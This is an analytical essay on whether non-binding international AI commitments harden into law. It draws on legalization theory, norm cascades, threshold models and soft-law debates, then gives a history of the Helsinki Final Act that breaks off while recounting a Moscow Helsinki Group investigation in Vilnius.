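# Norm cascades and the Helsinki effect as precedents for soft law hardening

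## Non-binding commitments and the claim that they harden into law

Soft law consists of written international commitments that are not intended to be legally binding. Declarations, codes of conduct and statements of principle are usually soft law, as is nearly everything governments have jointly promised about artificial intelligence (AI). Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as treaties in force and national statutes. Soft law hardens when a treaty or domestic law makes its content binding.

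Defenders of non-binding AI agreements argue that such commitments can harden into law, and they cite a few famous precedents. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of aspirations, and binding human rights treaties came later. The Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security, cooperation and human rights that 35 states signed in 1975, never became a treaty, yet the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that its human rights norms contributed to the end of communist rule (the "Helsinki effect"). The general theory of norm cascades describes how a standard of behaviour spreads rapidly because each government that adopts it makes the next adoption more likely. How strongly the precedents and the theory support non-binding AI agreements depends partly on what "hardening" means, and people use the word for several different things.

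### What makes a commitment binding

A document's title does not determine its legal force. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is a treaty if it is in writing, is governed by international law, is meant to create legal rights and duties, and is made between states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. The 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong meets these conditions, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment does not. Negotiators often deliberately choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations. UN members must register their treaties with the UN, so drafters can also disclaim legal force by specifying that a text cannot be registered, as the states at Helsinki did with the Final Act.

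Legal force is only one of the things that make a rule strong. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree and can be high while the others are low.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds its parties. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations provides that an embassy's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". If a host government seizes them, the other state can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits, retaliate lawfully. Under a non-binding text, that state can protest and apply political pressure. It is less clear whether this difference changes what governments do. Abbott and colleagues leave the question open, observing only that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states think the difference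 matters.

Precision is the extent to which a rule spells out the conduct it requires. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. Vague rules can work in national law because judges fill them in over time. States often have no judge between them, so each government interprets its own vague promises, and a clause like the one in North America's labour agreement requiring "high labor standards" is very hard to breach. A precise rule does not necessarily restrain anyone, though. If drivers normally do 50 and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, that vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 leaves their speed unchanged.

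Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property delegates a lot, because a standing dispute system can rule against a member. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority.

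Some AI agreements already combine explicit prohibitions or binding status with weak or no enforcement. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI explicitly rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that China and Russia both signed on to it. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty, but its means of enforcement are weak. Critics in Computing's *UK signs AI agreement with EU and USA* complained that it has no fines or sanctions and relies mainly on monitoring.

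Abbott and colleagues call any arrangement "soft" if it is weak on some of these dimensions, even if it is a treaty. Their example of growing legalization is the ozone regime, which went from a vague convention in 1985 to the detailed Montreal Protocol in 1987. Precision increased, but both treaties were binding, so they are not a precedent for hardening under the narrower definition of soft law.

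Treaties bind in stages. A state usually signs early, and where a treaty calls for ratification, signing does not yet commit the state to its terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes such a signature as a sign of willingness to continue the treaty-making process, with a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state that has signed then ratifies the treaty to accept it as binding. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines entry into force as the moment the treaty becomes legally binding. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* compares a treaty to a contract that binds only those who have consented, and even a state that has ratified may have to wait for others to do the same before the treaty takes effect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from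 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980.

When Computing reported that Britain had signed the AI convention, Britain had agreed only to continue the treaty-making process and not to undermine the result.

### Four outcomes that share one word

A soft-law text can lead to a treaty, which is what most people mean by hardening. The standard example comes from human rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 imposed legal obligations, spelled out rights that the Universal Declaration had only sketched eighteen years earlier, and set up modest institutions to implement them.

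A non-binding commitment can also lead to a domestic statute or regulation while the international text stays non-binding. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. The arrangement is voluntary, but the United States and the European Union have written its control lists into their own export rules (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). An exporter who ignores the lists therefore breaks American or European law.

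Sometimes the text stays non-binding and gains only tighter procedures, such as regular reports, peer review or public ratings. The Financial Action Task Force is an informal body that the G7 group of rich democracies set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It developed standards, later began checking countries against them, and now publishes which ones fall short. Banks then reduce their dealings with the countries on its blacklist, so a poor rating does harm. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests a similar scheme for AI.

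Sometimes conduct changes with no change in law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, though no law required them to. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker that checked the companies after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. It is unclear from this count how many would have published something anyway, and the same problem affects almost every claim that a non-binding commitment changed conduct.

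The sections that follow sort every case by these four outcomes: a treaty, a domestic statute, tighter but still non-binding procedures, and changed conduct with no change in law. A single case can have more than one outcome, but achieving one is weak evidence that it achieved the others. For example, Wassenaar's lists became law in major exporting countries, yet Al Ramiah and colleagues cite scholars who see no noticeable effect on weapon sales, because the economic incentive to keep selling was so strong. Abbott and colleagues keep compliance out of their definition of legalization for a related reason. If law were defined as rules that states obey, nobody could ask whether making a rule legal gets states to obey it.

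The two famous precedents also fall on different sides of this distinction. People who cite the Universal Declaration are mostly making a claim about law, while the claim about Helsinki is about conduct. Even conclusive evidence for the Helsinki claim would not show that soft law turns into hard law.

International lawyers recognise another route, which the four outcomes leave aside. A rule can become binding as customary law, without ratification, when states follow it and come to accept it as obligatory. The United Nations guide gives the Universal Declaration as an example. Custom is hard to use for comparing cases because it has no signing date and lawyers disagree sharply over when a soft text has become customary law.

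### The complaint and the reply

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments to regulate the technology and that critics found it too generic to protect the public. In JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges are no substitute for regulation that can prevent abuses and give victims a remedy.

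Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, had already urged governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. After the 2025 Paris summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the whole exercise a "pantomime of progress". The number of texts does not answer this criticism, because most of them are non-binding. GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, notes that this is true of the vast majority of the more than 1,300 national and international AI policies recorded by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) also blames the format. It describes the Indian summit as too crowded, with too many agendas, and recommends working out solutions in smaller groups that could later scale up.

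Optimists reply that critics are judging the process too early. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, a guest post for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), the lawyer Marco Pasqua writes that "soft law in AI is bridging toward hard law". On this view, voluntary texts let people try out ideas such as risk assessments and audits before legislators write them into statutes. Pasqua's main evidence is the EU's AI Act, whose transparency and accountability requirements go back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019.

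That is a fair example of ideas moving from guidance into law, but a weaker example of an international commitment hardening, because the guidelines were expert advice within the EU and involved no promises between governments. Pasqua concedes that firms and states may ignore soft law when commercial or political pressure is strong.

The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that a well-crafted General Assembly resolution could do for AI what the Universal Declaration did for human rights, and prepare the ground for later treaties. It argues that governments have little choice but to begin with declarations and norms, because treaties take painstaking negotiation and will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Some of these declarations and norms may eventually become law, while others stay voluntary. But the paper also expects universal texts to settle at the lowest common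 denominator, and calls a robust global scheme under international law "a distant prospect".

Al Ramiah and colleagues are even more guarded. They propose a "pause button" for AI, a global system that would stop dangerous training runs by controlling access to computing power. They count soft law among several "critical transitional tools", useful for early coordination and for building momentum towards treaties. But they write that "voluntary measures will not suffice", because the economic and political incentives to defect are too strong. Someone can accept all they say about soft law as a transitional tool and still think the world would be in serious trouble if it went no further.

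Non-binding agreements can also be defended without claiming that they harden into law. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, values them because they are quick to adopt, easy to adapt and open to companies and civil society as well as states. They also attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope for later treaties. If governments join because they face no penalty for breaking the agreement, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that any of them would accept a binding version.

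The optimistic reply helps with AI only if three further questions have good answers. One is whether the precedents happened the way their admirers describe. When a treaty follows a declaration, the declaration may have done much to bring it about, or the drafters may have wanted a treaty from the start. The influence of the Helsinki Final Act is even harder to establish, because there are many other explanations for the fall of communist governments.

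People remember the declarations that became law and forget the rest, so these few successes don't show how likely soft law is to harden. Abbott and colleagues found no consistent trend in legalization. It rose in the ozone regime, stayed roughly constant for whaling, and declined when governments gave up fixed exchange rates. They also note that states often choose softer forms where norms are in dispute and governments guard their autonomy, which is presumably where binding agreements are hardest to reach. Some soft law may even take the place of binding rules instead of leading to them.

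The conditions that produced hardening in the past may not hold for AI. Rivalry between the United States and China and commercial pressure on AI companies are obvious reasons for doubt. There may also be too little time. The Universal Declaration took eighteen years to lead to a treaty text on civil and political rights, while Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

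## Theories of how norms spread and become law

Norms often spread slowly for decades and then very quickly. Women's suffrage is the standard example. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but by 1930 only 20 countries had given women the vote. Some 48 more followed in the next 20 years. If commitments on AI spread the same way, a few years of summits without binding law are weak evidence that they have failed.

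In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) explain this curve with a three-stage "life cycle". They generalised from existing research, with examples mainly from women's rights and the laws of war, and they offer many of their claims as hypotheses for others to test. One hypothesis is that norms now spread faster. The norm on violence against women went from its first campaigns to a cascade in under twenty years. That is still much longer than the one or two years within which dangerous AI has been forecast to arrive.

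Their theory is about norms, which are shared standards of proper behaviour. They separate the question of whether a norm exists from whether it affects conduct. The best evidence for a norm is that governments feel they must justify breaking it. A government that explains why it needs an exception has recognised the norm, even if it doesn't change its behaviour.

### Three stages and a tipping point

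Norms begin with "norm entrepreneurs", campaigners who have strong views about how others ought to behave. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant's group had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very hard to explain such people's actions without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea.

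Norm entrepreneurs work mainly by persuasion, and their success depends heavily on how they describe the problem. Campaigners made little progress against "female circumcision" because the term linked the practice to male circumcision, which many people value. They won far more support once they called it mutilation and a form of violence against women. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and the organisation limits what they can promote. Many World Bank economists resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

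Once enough states have adopted a norm, a cascade begins (the term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein), and states adopt the norm for different reasons. Early adopters, international organisations and campaign networks press the remaining states with praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. Governments give in because they want to belong and want other states to see them as legitimate, and because leaders like people to think well of them. Legitimacy abroad also helps governments at home, where citizens compare their government with others. For example, before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without any domestic pressure.

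In the third stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically. Few people now debate, for example, whether medical staff should have immunity in war. Internalization happens largely through professional training and habit. Soldiers, doctors and lawyers learn certain values as part of the job.

Finnemore and Sikkink expect most norms to need written international rules or organisations before they can reach a tipping point, because these settle what counts as a violation and how states will respond to one. But the cascade of women's suffrage began without international rules. Each country that adopted it changed its domestic law, and there was no international text to harden. A norm cascade and the hardening of soft law are therefore separate events, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

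The best-known part of the theory is Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative hypothesis, based on their reading of the research, that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were roughly a third of the total, as were the 60 that supported a landmine ban in May 1997, seven months before twice as many signed a treaty. The threshold is only a minimum, so a norm that reaches it may still stall. Researchers also located these tipping points after the cascades had happened, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when.

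They add that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot properly achieve its purpose without them. For a weapons ban, these are the countries that make or use the weapon. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some of the critical states, but not all.

Comparing the number of signatures on a declaration with the one-third mark makes little sense unless signing means adopting the conduct. In 2026, 86 countries, well over a third of the world's states, signed the Indian summit's declaration on AI. Signing required no particular change from anyone, whereas a country that adopted women's suffrage had to let women vote.

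A norm's content may also affect how well it spreads. In earlier work, Sikkink and Margaret Keck argued that norms spread especially well if they demand legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, particularly when the causal chain to the victim is short. This might explain why the campaign against alcohol failed internationally while many of the same people succeeded with suffrage. The political scientist Richard Price rejected this kind of explanation for the ban on chemical weapons, arguing that these weapons are no more terrible than others. If Keck and Sikkink are right, a norm against AI-generated sexual images of children should spread much more easily than a limit on training runs, where the causal chain to any victim is long and disputed.

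### A cascade among ten states

In a simple model, tipping can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines a crowd that may or may not riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter used 100 people, but the arithmetic is easier with ten states deciding whether to adopt a rule.

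Suppose the ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 adopts the rule unprompted. The state with threshold 1 now sees one adopter and follows. That makes two adopters, which is enough for the state with threshold 2, and the process continues until all ten have adopted.

If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first state still adopts, but no state is willing to be the second, and adoption stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nine of the ten states are as willing as before. An observer comparing the two groups would probably conclude that the first supported the rule and the second opposed it. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

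Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a full cascade. For every possible number of adopters L, from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L states must have a threshold of L or less. In the second example, only one state has a threshold of 1 or less, so the condition fails at L = 1 and adoption stops after one state.

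The equation r(t+1) = F(r(t)) describes the same process, where r(t) is the share of the group that has adopted by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Adoption stops once r = F(r). Granovetter solved this for 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is slightly higher.

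The tipping point in the model depends on the states' thresholds, so a third of the group is not special. If three of ten states have a threshold of 0 and the other seven have a threshold of 3, the first three adopt and the rest follow at once. If one of those three has a threshold of 3 instead, adoption stops at two. Other sets of thresholds would tip at a tenth or at a half. The original set, from 0 to 9, has no tipping point, because each adoption sets off exactly one more. There is no good reason to expect AI norms to tip at the same share of states as suffrage did.

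In the version of the example most relevant to AI, the only two states that hold the technology have thresholds of 8 and 9 and will never adopt the rule. The other eight, with thresholds of 0 to 7, still adopt it one after another. The cascade reaches eight of the ten states without changing the conduct of the two that hold the technology. It gets that far only because the two refusers have the highest thresholds. If the states with thresholds 2 and 3 had refused instead, adoption would have stopped at two states.

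A refusal may also depend on who else has joined. Granovetter lets some people count for more than others. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and another person will join once half the crowd has. If this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and friends count double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins.

Governments may give most weight to what their rivals do. Suppose each of the two states with the technology would adopt the rule if the other did, and neither cares what the other eight states do. Neither will then adopt it first, even though both would accept it. A treaty that takes effect only when both have ratified could solve this problem, but more signatures from the other eight would not.

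Real governments don't follow thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko added slight randomness to each decision in their model, so that people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes joined too early or dropped out. This restarted many stalled cascades, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap in thresholds. The effect was much stronger in larger groups, so it is least likely to help where only two or three governments matter.

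The model takes thresholds as given, but norm entrepreneurs try to lower them. A government's threshold is also hard to know before the government acts, although laboratory experiments have tested tipping in small groups of people. The model is better at showing possible outcomes than at forecasting.

### Norms that lose ground

A common objection to the life cycle is that it assumes norms keep advancing. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach a tipping point and that completing the cycle is not inevitable. But they mostly discuss norms that fail to spread, and say much less about norms that spread widely and then decay.

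Established norms sometimes decay. Ryder McKeown's article *Norm Regress* (2009) examined the American use of torture after the attacks of September 2001. The ban on torture had seemed as settled as any norm, yet senior officials authorised methods that broke it and then defended them in public. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

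The simplest threshold model has the same limitation, because nobody who joins can leave. Granovetter mentions the possibility of a "reverse bandwagon", which the example of the ten states can illustrate. Suppose all ten have joined, with thresholds of 0 to 9, and any state can leave once too few others remain. If the state with threshold 9 quits, the other nine still see enough adopters and stay. If the state with threshold 0 quits for good, the state with threshold 9 sees only eight others and leaves too. The state with threshold 8 then sees only seven, and so on until nobody is left. In general, each state that quits causes every state with a higher threshold to leave, so losing an early champion does far more damage than losing a reluctant latecomer.

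Internalization would prevent this collapse. A government that follows a norm out of habit no longer checks what others are doing, so its threshold is effectively zero. Law can have a similar effect by making a norm harder to abandon. A state usually has to give formal notice before it quits a treaty, and a legislature has to vote to repeal a statute, but a government can drop a declaration by ignoring it. This suggests that hardening may matter more for keeping states committed than for recruiting them.

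### How a text without legal force can constrain a government

A declaration that no court can enforce may still help people embarrass a government. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Keck and Sikkink describe how this works when a government ignores or represses its domestic critics. The critics send information to allies abroad, such as campaign groups, who lobby their own governments and international organisations, which then put pressure on the first government. Keck and Sikkink call this a "boomerang" because the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force.

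A written commitment helps a government's critics because it gives them a standard that the government has already accepted. They can compare its conduct with that standard and publish the discrepancies without first having to argue for the standard. But the commitment has no effect unless someone collects the evidence and someone abroad has influence over the government and is willing to use it.

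Some campaigns start with international groups rather than local people. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes groups that meet an obstacle in international policy, then start a campaign and bring in local partners. An active transnational network is therefore weak evidence of local demand.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the boomerang into a "spiral model" in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). A government begins by repressing its critics. When foreign groups publicise the abuses, it denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. If the pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners, often to protect aid or trade. These concessions give domestic groups room to organise and make it harder for the government to keep rejecting the standard. It may then accept the norm formally, by ratifying treaties and changing its laws, and finally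 begin to obey it. Governments can get stuck at any point or return to repression, so a norm can harden into law without a lasting change in conduct.

Entrapment is the part of the spiral in which a government's own words limit its choices. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) uses the idea to explain why the European Union opened its accession process to ten Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998. Opponents of enlargement had more bargaining power than its supporters. But the supporters appealed to the EU's long-standing claim to be a community of liberal European democracies, which the opponents could not easily reject without disowning their own principles. Schimmelfennig calls this strategic use of shared values "rhetorical action". Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* finds the same tactic in Volodymyr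 Zelenskyy's campaign for Ukraine's membership.

Turkey is a harder case. Turkish politicians also appealed to the EU's stated values, and the EU agreed to hold membership talks. *The EU's Rhetorical Entrapment in Enlargement Reconsidered* (2012) argues that this decision still required bargaining between governments and that their political agendas shaped it. Shared principles may have made it awkward for the EU to refuse outright, but they have not secured Turkey's membership.

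Entrapment also depends on how specific a promise is. A government or company that promises to publish a safety report by a certain date can be trapped if it misses the date, but a promise of "trustworthy" AI is probably too vague to have this effect. The boomerang may also fit the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, poorly. American critics can usually lobby and sue at home, so they need foreign allies less, and foreign campaigners have little leverage over Beijing.

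### Soft law as a step or a substitute

Whether a soft text also makes a binding one more likely is a separate dispute.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain why soft law appeals to governments. Binding agreements are slow to negotiate, and they are risky when nobody knows how a problem will develop. A softer agreement lets governments learn how its terms work in practice, and sometimes they then move on to a harder one. But Abbott and Snidal also think that governments often prefer soft law for its own sake. Their argument explains how soft law can lead to hard law, without implying that it usually does.

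On this account, whether a soft text hardens into law depends a lot on why governments chose it. Experience may reassure governments that were unsure how much a binding rule would burden them, but those that wanted to keep their freedom of action may become less willing to give it up as they learn more. A government that becomes convinced AI will decide wars has more reason to fear its rivals' use of it, but also more reason to refuse limits on its own.

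Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), object that accounts of soft law as a step toward hard law pay too little attention to conflict. When powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs of a rule, they promote rival texts in different organisations. They can then use soft law to weaken existing hard law. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food.

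The prospect of hardening can itself make soft law more difficult to negotiate. The international Codex Alimentarius Commission writes voluntary food standards. After a 1995 World Trade Organization agreement gave those standards weight in trade disputes, governments fought much harder over their wording. States may agree easily on a declaration because they expect it to stay harmless, and they may stop agreeing if they come to believe it will harden.

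In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Floridi argues against soft law for AI specifically, although Floridi had defended soft law before and sat on the expert group behind the EU's 2019 AI guidelines. The article distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves towards binding rules through successive versions, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes the place of enforcement. Floridi considers most international soft law on AI substitutive.

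The argument begins with an analogy to inflation. A first declaration can establish a consensus and a second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, without enforcement, each new text has less influence than the last. The title refers to "crying wolf", but unlike in the fable, the danger is real every time. People stop responding because they have learned that no institution will act on the warning. Meanwhile the incentives stay the same. A government or company loses nothing by joining a declaration but may damage its reputation by refusing, so the rational choice is to sign and change very little.

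Floridi thinks the excess of principles does active harm. Advocates spend their limited time on advisory panels and drafting sessions, and politicians can answer demands for regulation by pointing to the principles they have signed. Some of the excess is accidental, because every organisation wants to show that it is relevant, but some is deliberate, because companies and states that dislike binding rules benefit from having many weak ones.

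To tell the two kinds of soft law apart while negotiators are still drafting a text, Floridi proposes four indicators:

- a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- an explicit statement that the text prepares the way for a binding instrument, with a specific timeline;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, as opposed to general principles for everyone;
- monitoring or reporting obligations, however minimal.

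Floridi writes that a text with none of the four indicators is "almost certainly substitutive", and that a text with all four can still fail if political will collapses. Floridi also calls the indicators "necessary, not sufficient", a much stricter test that, taken literally, would mean a text with a reporting duty but no treaty timeline cannot be iterative. The looser test is more plausible, because the OECD's AI principles, which Floridi treats as a partial exception among AI texts, owe their success to peer review and to their influence on the EU's AI Act. Even the looser test is hard to reconcile with the Universal Declaration, whose text contains none of the four indicators.

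The evidence for inflation is also mixed. Floridi cites research on false alarms, which finds that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when nothing follows. This makes the mechanism plausible but is only indirect evidence about governments. The main historical example is the digital industry's self-regulation between 2004 and 2019, when companies produced many codes and ethics boards that changed little. The EU then passed binding laws on data protection, digital markets and AI. One could read this history as evidence that the visible failure of soft law helps bring about hard law.

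Floridi reasonably replies that the EU could legislate, whereas no comparable body exists for the whole world. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, grew out of decades of non-binding frameworks, but it also had a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a well-defined subject. Floridi thinks international AI governance mostly lacks all three.

Floridi also says that the argument would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. This test is clear but hard to carry out, because growing alarm about AI could produce both more declarations and more treaties, even if the declarations did nothing to bring about the treaties.

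Inflation and a cascade can happen together, although they look like opposites. A cascade increases the number of states that adopt a norm, while inflation increases the number of texts that repeat it. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the Indian summit's declaration in 2026, but both declarations were non-binding.

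### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about the historical cases, and some observations would count against each of them.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle (Finnemore and Sikkink) | Domestic campaigns drive early adoptions. After about a third of states, including some critical ones, others follow without domestic pressure. | Late adopters still need strong domestic campaigns, or norms often collapse after a cascade. |
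| Thresholds (Granovetter) | Similar groups of states can end up with very different levels of adoption. | Adoption closely follows the average willingness of states, whatever others do. |
| Boomerang, spiral and entrapment | Conduct changes most where local critics can use the text, foreign allies have leverage and the government cares about its standing. | Conduct changes just as much in places without these conditions. |
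| Soft law as a step (Abbott and Snidal) | Where uncertainty was the obstacle, texts become harder as governments learn more. | Governments learn a great deal and the texts stay as soft as before. |
| Soft law as an opponent (Shaffer and Pollack) | Powerful states that disagree about costs promote rival texts. | Soft texts regularly harden despite such disagreements. |
| Soft law as a substitute (Floridi) | Each further declaration without enforcement makes a binding agreement less likely. | Successive declarations make a binding agreement more likely. |

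The Helsinki Final Act is mainly a test of the third row. It gave critics in the Soviet bloc a text their own governments had signed, and those critics had foreign allies willing to use it.

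## How the Helsinki Final Act was used against governments that signed it, 1975 to 1990

The leaders of 33 European countries, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, at the end of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which had opened in July 1973. The Act deals mostly with borders, trade, science and military exercises. Its passages on human rights are short, but by the end of 1975 Soviet dissidents were quoting them to bring foreign pressure on their own government.

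### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union had been proposing a European peace treaty since 1954, mainly to get other governments to accept the borders left by the Second World War. The Final Act calls all frontiers in Europe inviolable, and Soviet officials treated it as a substitute for that treaty. The National Security Archive (2006), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes from Soviet records that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, believed he had an understanding with the American administration. He took the agreement to mean secure borders and non-interference in internal affairs, and did not fully appreciate what protest movements might do with its humanitarian provisions.

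Western governments wanted promises about how states treat their own citizens and about the movement of people and information. They also wanted the Soviet Union to accept that the United States and Canada had a place in European security. Small central European countries feared a surprise attack and asked for advance notice of military exercises. Eastern governments asked for better trade. Malta and Yugoslavia held out for a section on the Mediterranean, which they could do because every decision needed the consent of all 35 states. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Belgrade Followup Meeting to the CSCE* (1978) describes the result as a complicated pattern of trade-offs. The Commission, a body of legislators and officials that Congress created in June 1976 to check compliance, was a party to the disputes it recorded.

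Many Americans thought the bargain was a bad one. Senator Robert Dole recalled in a 1977 speech that President Gerald Ford had been criticised for going to Helsinki, and that the Final Act had become an issue in the 1976 election (U.S. Helsinki Commission, *The Belgrade CSCE Meeting*, 1977). Dole added that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The border provisions also gave Moscow less than it might seem, since the Final Act allows frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement.

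### What the text contains

The negotiators sorted their subjects into three "baskets". Basket I contains ten principles for relations between states, together with measures to make military exercises less alarming. Basket II covers trade, industry, science, technology and the environment. Basket III deals with contacts between people, information, culture and education.

The promises in Basket III vary a lot in precision. Governments agreed to treat requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", and an outsider would find it hard to prove that they hadn't. But they also agreed to reconsider rejected requests at reasonably short intervals and to charge fees only for successful ones. They promised to give foreign journalists more opportunities to speak personally with their sources, and to tell any they expelled the reasons.

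Two of the ten principles are in tension. Principle VI bars states from intervening in affairs "falling within the domestic jurisdiction" of another state, while Principle VII requires them to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and to act in conformity with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When a government imprisons a critic, other governments can object under Principle VII, and the government can reject their objections as intervention under Principle VI. The drafters declared all ten principles to be of primary significance, without ranking them, and asked that each be interpreted in the light of the others.

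Principle VII also confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights", and Principle IX recognises that organisations and individuals have a role in cooperation between states. Soviet citizens who checked their government's conduct could therefore claim that the government had invited them to do so.

Three clauses on procedure mattered as much as the principles. One makes the text ineligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. Neither side disputed that the Final Act therefore lacked a treaty's legal force. At a review meeting in November 1977, the Polish delegate described the Final Act as a set of declarations of intent with political and moral backing, and Representative John Buchanan replied that the United States agreed.

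The CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) also obliges each state to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". The Soviet newspapers *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. Soviet readers could then quote its promises about human rights from the official press, without needing forbidden literature.

A third clause promised a meeting in Belgrade in 1977 for "a thorough exchange of views" on how far states had kept their commitments. The clause guaranteed only that meeting and left the delegates there to arrange any others. Floridi proposes four signs that soft law is moving towards binding rules. The Final Act clearly had one, a review mechanism, and at least for military exercises it had two more, specific duties and reporting. It lacked the fourth, a statement that a treaty would follow.

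### From a school in Vilnius to Belgrade

On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced the formation of the Moscow Helsinki Group at a press conference for Western journalists. Its members were monitors, people outside government who record and publish breaches of a commitment. The group had eleven founders, and ten more people joined later. Its first statement gave names and addresses. Its full name described it as a group to "promote" observance of the Helsinki agreements, a deliberate show of loyalty to a state that had signed them. The group wanted its findings to reach the other 34 governments in time for the Belgrade meeting.

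Most complaints reached the Moscow Helsinki Group through chains of acquaintances or from "messengers", often workers or peasants, who travelled long distances to find a member. One complaint whose course is mostly documented concerned seven boys whom a school in Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, had expelled in their final year. According to the complaint, they were expelled for attending church and visiting Viktoras Petkus, a well-known Catholic activist. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981), which draws on material from the group itself, describes what happened next.

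Lyudmila Alekseeva, one of the group's founders, went to Lithuania to check the story. She and the Lithuanian poet Tomas Venclova met the republic's education minister, who had apparently never heard of the group. The minister said that the boys had behaved like hooligans and that the school had followed the law, so there would be a record of the teachers' vote. At the school, an official said that the secretary had taken the record home to copy, although the expulsions were already a month old. Four teachers gave confused and contradictory explanations.

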